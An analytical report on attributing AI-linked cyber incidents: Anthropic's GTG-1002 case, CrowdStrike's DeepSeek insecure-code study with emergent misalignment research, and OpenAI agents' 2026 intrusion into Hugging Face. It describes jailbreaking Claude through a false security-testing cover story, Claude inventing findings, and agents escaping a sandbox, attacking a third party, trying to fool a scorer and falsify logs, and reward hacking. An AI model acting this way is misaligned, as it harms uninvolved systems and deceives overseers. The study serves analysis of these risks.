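Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service. It acknowledged that it could not see what GTG-1002 might have done with other companies' models, and its logs would not show what the later teams did with the access they received. An order from a ministry to a contractor would normally not pass through Claude either.

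AI adds another difficulty because the logs include the model's own account of its work. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. An investigator who counted intrusions from Claude's summaries would have counted some that never happened. Anthropic validated the successful intrusions, which may partly explain why its total was so much smaller than the number of targets. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyze the investigation's data, so it presumably had to check that work too.

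### The missing evidence

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the techniques it described. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored spying that included detailed indicators, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners.

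Indicators would have let outsiders test the attribution. For example, a security company that had followed Chinese hackers for years could have compared GTG-1002's servers with those in its records and confirmed or disputed the overlap Klein described.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the same US agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the intrusions but wanted to know more about Claude's role in them. Nobody outside the company knew how often people had to intervene, where the model had made up results, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

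Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. That arrangement protects some potential victims and keeps the group from learning exactly which of its servers Anthropic had found, but it does less for organizations without such an agreement. Anthropic has since changed its position, at least for other groups. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several of them, one a Russian espionage operation.

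Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this account. In its report, Anthropic argues that the abilities that made Claude useful to the intruders also make it "crucial for cyber defense", and it urges security teams to experiment with AI. Anthropic sells AI to defenders, so it benefits if they believe that attackers already have it. It is also less embarrassing for the company to have been fooled by a professional foreign intelligence service than by an amateur.

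But the disclosure could also have hurt Anthropic, since the company was telling customers that its product had helped spies break into organizations and had invented some of the results. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want an outside check, but it isn't evidence that the attribution is wrong.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could build something in private. She concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen" and may have been sending Washington a message about what they could do.

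The cover story counts against this, because people who want attention have less reason to disguise their work. The operators may have found Claude better than the alternatives and accepted the risk of losing some accounts. Her observation could also be weak evidence against attributing the intrusions to a state, since a group with no private model of its own would have needed Claude more.

China denied the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin told Bloomberg's reporter that he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and objected to "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Beijing complained that Anthropic had shown no evidence, and Western security researchers were writing something similar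 the same week.

### Whether anyone has confirmed it

No government or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution by October 2026. Many official and specialist documents repeat it, but the ones that name a source rely on Anthropic.

MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalog of hacking groups and techniques, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". This wording is more cautious than Anthropic's, because "likely" leaves room for error and "nexus" means only some connection with China, not necessarily state sponsorship. MITRE did not investigate the intrusions itself, and it cites a single source for nearly every detail in its entry. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page is more cautious still, referring to a "purported" Chinese state-linked group that "allegedly" got around Claude's safeguards.

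Members of Congress also relied on Anthropic's account. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, it cited Anthropic's disclosures and public reporting but mentioned no finding by an American agency. Senators Hassan and Ernst credited the claim to Anthropic in their letter to the national cyber director.

Anthropic gave information to the authorities during its investigation, so American agencies may know more than they have published. Their silence is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's attribution.

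Some retellings made Anthropic's judgment more definite or added to it. Rob Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote of a "Chinese Communist Party-sponsored group" and about 30 American targets, although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. The *GTG-1002* entry in Malpedia, a catalog of malware and hacking groups, describes an 18-month campaign focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report. An investigator who compared a new intrusion with that entry could find a match, or rule one out, based on details that nobody had established.

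### Misuse by a state and a finding about the model

If Anthropic is right about China, the state label fits, because people directed the campaign and set its goals, while Claude supplied only skill and labor. The label also helps victims, because a company that has lost data to a foreign intelligence service has different worries from one that has lost it to an extortionist. Governments can respond to a state with sanctions or indictments.

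The operators got Claude's help by claiming to do defensive security testing, even though Anthropic describes the model as "extensively trained to avoid harmful behaviors". Attributing the intrusions to China does not explain why this false claim worked. Anthropic's two accounts of it differ slightly. In the full report, the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms, while in the post they told Claude that it was such an employee itself.

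Some of this is hard to avoid. Security firms hire people to break into their clients' systems, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. Claude could not check with the supposed client, and the framework kept each copy from seeing the whole attack. But at least one task should have looked strange even on its own. Claude sorted a company's private data by intelligence value, which someone testing the company's defenses has little reason to do. The sustained volume of activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

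Claude did what its users wanted when it accepted the cover story, but neither the operators nor Anthropic wanted it to invent results, such as passwords that did not work. The invention was therefore unsanctioned, even though it happened during an operation that people directed and even though it made the intruders less effective. Anthropic treated it as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks and did not say what caused it. A company using Claude for honest security work would have had the same problem.

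These findings about Claude would be equally true if the operators had worked for another state or for no state, and Anthropic controls most of the remedies. It improved its classifiers for malicious requests and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. By September 2026, it reported that the operating model used by GTG-1002 had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", a spread that sanctions on China would have done little to prevent.

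The two accounts of the case are compatible, since one concerns who is responsible for the intrusions and the other concerns what Anthropic needed to fix. The evidence for the second is stronger. Anthropic saw the cover story and the false results directly in its own records, but it had to infer a government's role from clues that it mostly kept private. The attribution to a state got most of the attention, even though it was the less certain part of the report.

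### What the press and Congress took up

News outlets generally led with China. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025) states the attribution as fact, and the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) names the hackers before the model. The title of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* could suggest that the hackers had broken into Anthropic. CyberScoop and Live Science focused more on the model, mainly on how much of the work it had done without help.

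In its letter, the House committee called the incident "a significant inflection point" because it showed what a well-resourced state-sponsored actor could now do, CyberScoop reported. The committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on December 17, 2025, and the company sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that he told the members the hackers had not broken into the company or compromised the model's internal code.

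*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the transcript of a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing. In his opening remarks, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired it, warned that AI could make hostile actions harder to detect and attribute, then discussed how China and Russia were investing in AI. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, agreed that China was the most active cyber threat, attacked President Trump's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell advanced AI chips there, and asked Congress to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Neither man's opening remarks mentioned the false cover story or the invented results.

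## November 2025: insecure code from DeepSeek, state design or side effect of training

On November 20, 2025, a week after Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group for misusing Claude, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The report describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. The model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, such as Tibet. Because there was no break-in, attribution here means finding the cause of the fault. DeepSeek could have built it in, perhaps on the government's orders, or it could have arisen by accident during training.

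### What CrowdStrike tested

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and databases. Each task came with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers changed who the code was for by adding phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The tasks stayed the same, so the added words should not have affected the code's security. The researchers gave each model every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

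A second AI model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers to check the grader, which was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike tested the published model directly instead of using DeepSeek's app or online service. No outside filter could alter the answers, so any political effect had to come from the model's weights. For comparison, CrowdStrike also reports results for two open models from Western companies and a smaller version of R1.

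With nothing added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time, which was competitive with the 16 percent that Uren (2025) gives for a Western model in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. When R1 was told in the system prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, its rate rose to 27.2 percent.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a web app for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working app but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrators' page. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote it.

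### How solid the effect is

CrowdStrike summarized its result as an increase of "up to 50%" in the likelihood of severe flaws. The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is a relative increase of 43 percent, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had chosen an especially bad case, because the company gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other kinds of project in Tibet.

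An earlier figure partly supports him. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* relays a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests from September 2025. In that report, DeepSeek's code for industrial control systems had flaws 22.8 percent of the time even when the prompt named no place or group. If both figures come from the same data, asking for control system code accounts for nearly half of the rise, and mentioning Tibet accounts for the other 4.4 percentage points.

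Chance may have contributed too. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. A rough calculation that treats every answer as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large in one or two of 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant differences for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Those results may rest on many more answers, but CrowdStrike does not give the rates or explain how it tested the differences.

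The one replication attempt that anyone seems to have published failed. On the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, described four approaches, each comparing politically sensitive prompts with neutral ones:

- grading code from 1 to 5 with an AI model, as CrowdStrike had
- asking the grader a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw
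- checking whether R1 became worse at programming in general
- running 282 tasks from an existing security test, which scans code with a conventional program instead of an AI grader

None of them showed a noticeable difference. But the first approach used only 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. If the true rates were 19 and 27 percent, a test of that size would detect the difference less than a third of the time. The grader also judged about 85 percent of R1's ordinary code vulnerable, so the rate had little room to rise, and the two teams were clearly not measuring the same thing.

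gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. The failed replication is therefore a modest reason to doubt the effect. Publishing the tasks and the grader's instructions would let others run a better test.

### Three explanations

CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts suggested three explanations to the Washington Post. The model might be sabotaging code under Chinese government directives. Its training data might be uneven, for instance if programming projects from Tibet were of lower quality or someone had tampered with them. Or the model might infer on its own that it should produce flawed code when told that a region is rebellious.

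By November, CrowdStrike tentatively favored an explanation close to the last of these. It said it lacked the information to assess the cause, but called it "unlikely" that DeepSeek had trained its models specifically to write insecure code and "plausible" that the flaws were a by-product of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. If DeepSeek trained R1 to comply, the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and then behaved badly when prompts contained them.

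R1's refusals are the best evidence that political rules had shaped the model itself. R1 sometimes noted that Falun Gong was a sensitive topic, planned a full answer anyway, and then refused in one sentence. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". But an open refusal is a poor form of sabotage, because the user will switch to another model.

The flaws don't look much like the work of a careful saboteur either. In one example, R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid in the requested programming language, so the institution could not have run it. The Uyghur app is more suspicious because it worked while exposing its users' data. But its flaw, a missing login check, is easy to notice, and an intelligence service would want a weakness that only it could find.

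Another result supports a learned association. The Islamic State had the highest reported rate in the September figures, at 42.1 percent. Most governments condemn it, so a model could learn to treat it as harmful without any order from Beijing. Poor source code is a less plausible explanation, since few programming projects can be openly labeled as the Islamic State's.

The effects of skewed data and political training are hard to separate completely, because a model trained on thousands of articles denouncing Falun Gong might form the same association without any political training.

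General weakness in DeepSeek's security work could explain some of the ordinary flaws. In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's models highly vulnerable to malicious instructions, such as commands to run malware, according to FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). Such weakness does not explain why code would get worse when a prompt mentions Tibet.

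If CrowdStrike's favored explanation is right, the flaws are misaligned behavior, because they result from a tendency DeepSeek did not intend. The Chinese government's rules would still be part of the cause, but accusing the government of ordering sabotage would be a false state attribution.

### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike based its explanation on emergent misalignment, a finding that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a smaller set of examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions that had nothing to do with programming.

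*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the team trained models on secure code, or on examples that presented insecure code as educational. So insecure code alone did not seem to be enough to cause it. The model may have learned something broader from the examples about what kind of assistant it was.

This finding fits DeepSeek's case imperfectly. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code and found that it expressed hostile opinions, while CrowdStrike hypothesizes that political training led to insecure code. Betley's models also misbehaved on many kinds of questions, whereas R1's extra flaws appeared when the prompt contained certain words.

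Later work has closed the second gap. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all other dishes were safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the researchers' ordinary questions. But when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. The researchers found the same kind of effect in models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, including DeepSeek V3.1.

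A developer can easily miss such a fault. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied one kind of emergent misalignment and found that light fine-tuning easily mitigates it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior, models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding examples. DeepSeek could therefore have released R1 without knowing that certain names made its code worse.

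These experiments show that an accident is possible, but not that one happened. The researchers chose their own training data, while outsiders don't know what DeepSeek used. No one in these experiments trained a model to follow Chinese political rules and then checked the security of its code, which would be the most direct test of CrowdStrike's idea.

### Models from other companies

If Chinese content rules cause such flaws, other Chinese models should have them too. The closest test so far is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen asked each model to write code, first with no user described and then for a US government agency. It also measured how often the models refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

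| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -18% | 2% |

A single government order to sabotage American software would probably have produced more similar results across the four companies. The figures also don't fit well with the insecure code being a simple by-product of political training, because MiniMax's model refused most often but its vulnerability score rose far less than Qwen's. Four models are too few to settle this, and the companies surely differ in many ways other than their political training.

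The study is also not a replication of CrowdStrike's. *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* says the prompts included Tibet, Uyghur and Falun Gong organizations, but Booz Allen published no vulnerability rates for them. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because of refusals. The appendix also says every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with an average refusal rate of 8 percent for DeepSeek's model.

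One example in the appendix suggests a possible cause between sabotage and accident. Asked for air-defense code, MiniMax's model recalled a rule against military work, considered refusing, and then wrote code with more errors than usual. A model that half refuses a task might do it badly without anyone having trained it to. But this was a single example that Booz Allen selected, and the rule concerned military work in general.

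*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied irrelevant demographic details about the user and found no systematic effect on security flaws in code from two Western models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5. It did not use political triggers, so it is only a partial control.

### From "unlikely" to "may intentionally"

CrowdStrike had reported missing security checks, but some accounts made the fault sound deliberate. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, suggests that DeepSeek inserted the bugs. A subheading calls the code a "backdoor", which usually means a hidden way in that someone built on purpose.

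FDD, a Washington think tank, put "may intentionally" in its headline, although CrowdStrike had called deliberate training unlikely. FDD also wrote that R1 added vulnerabilities only after its reasoning had ended, and took this as evidence of inherent bias, but CrowdStrike had described that pattern only for refusals. By contrast, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, which covered the September results, left open whether the cause was political rules or the training data.

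Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico that the research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren, who quotes him, thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify this claim. The study did not show that the party had used the model for anything.

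Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof of intentional flaws but still recommended banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. A ban doesn't strictly require such proof, since an agency has reason to avoid unreliable code whatever its cause. But Booz Allen and CrowdStrike both had a commercial interest in the problem they reported. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out that CrowdStrike sells security products and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services.

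The US Department of Homeland Security later barred DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, according to TheBlaze's *Homeland Security just BANNED this popular AI from the government* (2026). The order reportedly warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which covers both sabotage and ordinary mistakes. It also cited the risk that user data could reach the Chinese government, a concern that applies whether or not the code's flaws are deliberate. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that nobody has produced solid evidence for officials' fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models.

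### Tests that could separate the explanations

Because R1's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run more informative tests than those so far. The three explanations predict somewhat different results:

| Test | Deliberate sabotage | By-product of political training | Poor source code in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name remote places with no political meaning | No extra flaws | No extra flaws | Extra flaws |
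| Examine the flaws closely | Working code with hidden weaknesses | Careless errors, broken code and refusals | The same errors as in code from those places |
| Test a version from before the political training | No extra flaws, if the sabotage came later | No extra flaws | Extra flaws already present |

To tell sabotage from a by-product, researchers would need several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), not just one early version. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late, after a model has learned its task. If R1 had learned to refuse political requests well before its code got worse, an accident would be more likely, because training aimed at insecure code would probably have produced the flaws sooner.

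DeepSeek-V3, an older model that contributed to R1's training, allows a rough comparison, though the two models also differ in other ways. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and found similar censorship, but at a much lower rate than in R1. If political training causes the flaws, the same triggers should also cause fewer flaws in V3's code than in R1's.

Smaller models trained on R1's answers can help too. CrowdStrike found that one of them often had even stronger biases than R1. It was originally a different model, so it probably picked up the problem from R1's answers rather than from poor Tibetan code in R1's original data. Political biases do not always carry over, however. Semafor reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on a later DeepSeek model's answers, and that CTGT's model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs where DeepSeek's had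 denied the evidence. That result concerned political answers, so someone would still have to check the code the model writes.

The most direct evidence would be DeepSeek's training data and its engineers' instructions. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Chinese officials may therefore be able to find out whether the flaws were deliberate, while foreign governments have to infer this from the model's behavior.

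## July and August 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion and its unknown attacker

Hugging Face did not learn whose AI agents had broken into its servers in July 2026 until a week after it expelled them, when OpenAI asked it to cancel some stolen credentials. In the dispute over DeepSeek's code, by contrast, everyone knew which company had made the model and argued about why it behaved as it did. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish.

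### From a spreadsheet task to Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on its own computers. It left off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal package server.

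According to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, the trouble began on May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to break into the package server, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and began using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and on June 26 they took control of the server.

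OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this. One team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access around May 26. On June 27, responders traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI then closed the holes it had found. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

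Hugging Face eventually recovered records of about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, most of which achieved nothing. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and most of the events listed come from OpenAI's report.

- **July 9 (3,779 actions).** Agents got out of OpenAI's network and took over a poorly protected program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. They used it as a base.
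- **July 10 (1,135 actions).** Agents looked for ways in. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.
- **July 11 (7,677 actions).** Agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files and then run the agents' commands. Late that evening, a single stolen credential gave them control of several groups of internal servers.
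- **July 12 (3,892 actions).** Agents moved through the internal network and downloaded private files connected with hacking tests.
- **July 13 (1,130 actions).** Agents altered a private code repository, though the change never went into use. Hugging Face's security team cut off their network access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings by the weekend of July 11 and 12, but according to noze, nobody connected them while the attack was under way.

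### What Hugging Face could tell

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had already found that the agent seemed to run on a framework made for security research. That was a good clue, since the agents came from a security test. But criminals and spies also use researchers' tools, and the model was still unknown.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, assumed that people had sent the agent. He told Fortune that he believed his team had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, July 20, 2026). He thought this had made the intruder easier to beat.

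The same assumption may have affected how Hugging Face read its logs. In its disclosure, the company wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity", a phrase that suggests an intruder trying to mislead investigators. It did not explain which actions it counted as decoys. Some may have been failed attempts, since the agents made thousands.

Hugging Face did not name a state. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack, and The Stack wrote of an "unknown attacker". Nobody appears to have publicly blamed a government between July 16 and OpenAI's admission on July 21, though a social media post or a remark in a smaller publication would be easy to miss.

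China came up in that week's coverage because Hugging Face had analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. American commercial models had refused to do the analysis because their safeguards treated the investigators' requests as hacking. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, cited this as a reason not to restrict American models. The public argument was therefore more about safeguards than about who had attacked.

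The intrusion could easily have been wrongly attributed to a government. The intruder demanded no ransom, stole credentials for code and internal networks, and worked at a scale that people associate with governments. The 2025 exercises suggested a similar path to a false state attribution. Reuters reported that the FBI knew about the intrusion, but the public doesn't know when the FBI learned of it or whether its agents suspected a government. The FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

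### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the intrusion, contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

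On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own network, where agents in another test run were seizing control of servers. Nothing about this pointed to Hugging Face, but responders then found that agents had been storing files in a customer's account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

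Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and the next day it publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

None of these clues was conclusive by itself. The agents had found many of their credentials in public places, where another intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI does not explain where the two matching ones came from. The server name, which looks like stronger evidence, could also have meant that somebody had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there. In 1998, traffic from the Emirates had misled investigators in this way.

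OpenAI's own records ruled that out. They included its agents' actions and, in many cases, their reasoning, so the company could match particular test runs with what had happened on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could not have done this from its own forensics alone, even though they were unusually good. It had recovered some of the agent's own logs from the base on Modal's service, according to a passage from its July 27 timeline that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators rarely get an intruder's logs, but these did not reveal whose model had written them.

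The discovery also depended on luck. OpenAI states that the attacks on its own network were not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face, yet one of them set off the alert. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look for Hugging Face's credentials. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the attack on its own network, but OpenAI learned of the other break-in from Hugging Face.

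On July 19, a different OpenAI model found stolen keys and code for forging credentials that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain control of it. Analysts often treat shared keys and code as a sign that the same group carried out two intrusions, so this reuse would have confused investigators using conventional methods.

### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. But in an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Two of the reviewers were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

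Their account starts with tasks that were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness the agent had to use. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent). These made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task, so they did not need an answer key. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the way the test intended. They therefore looked for a way to deceive the scorer, and some went to Hugging Face for clues about it.

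Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built it, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

This explanation fits the evidence better than simple theft of the answers, because an impossible task has no solution to steal. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive mostly from what the agents did and took. The customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with hacking tests, which fits either motive. But the reviewers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

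OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent, which gave itself a two-part name beginning with PHASEONE (OpenAI has withheld the second part), sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest.

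In the intrusions that Anthropic blamed on China, signs that different teams had different jobs made a professional organization seem more likely. The agents in OpenAI's test divided up their work without any people, so a division of labor is now weaker evidence of a human organization.

The review also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the provider's record of their work. In about 7 percent of the records that the reviewers evaluated, agents had succeeded in places, usually by making it look as if they had run a different command. This was all on a small scale, and OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw. That is hard to reconcile with the review's finding unless OpenAI keeps other logs that the agents could not alter. Hugging Face's logs recorded many of the actions separately, so the finding that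 OpenAI's agents were responsible does not rest on the agents' own account.

### How independent the evidence is

Soon after OpenAI's admission, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat the company's account as marketing until an independent source corroborated it. It argued that a story about a model too powerful to contain also advertises the model.

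Wijk and colleagues have since supplied much of that corroboration. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

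OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they covered as July 7 to July 13. The reviewers put the official start at June 26, but nearly all the records they read date from July 7 or later. The incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope. Outsiders have therefore checked what the agents did in the week of the attack, but only OpenAI has described what its staff knew in May and June, and it has the strongest reason to present that part favorably.

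### The agents or the people who ran the test

When the story broke in July, Hannes Cools blamed the human decision to switch off safeguards, while Colin Shea-Blymyer emphasized how far the agents had acted on their own. The August reports contain evidence for both views.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. These findings support Cools better than anything he could have cited in July, because they show that people's choices about the setup had a very large effect.

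But the missing safeguards do not explain why the agents chose Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Nobody had told them to join, which supports Shea-Blymyer's view.

OpenAI traces part of this behavior to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident. Training had also made the main model involved, an internal research prototype, unusually persistent. OpenAI calls the result misaligned behavior.

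In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, said the case showed the problem of misspecified goals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told the magazine that "rogue" fits if it means behavior that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than a model developing malicious goals.

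Cools is right that people made the important decisions, but resuming the tests may have been a worse decision than switching off the safeguards. Developers have good reason to test a model's full abilities if they can contain the model. By July 7, OpenAI's responders had seen agents use the package server to pass messages and then take the server over. The company fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests with agents still connected to the same kind of server.

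Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control after a graduate student released it as an experiment in 1988. A reader replied that intent would be harder to prove this time and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The cases also differ because the student deliberately put his program on the internet, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off it.

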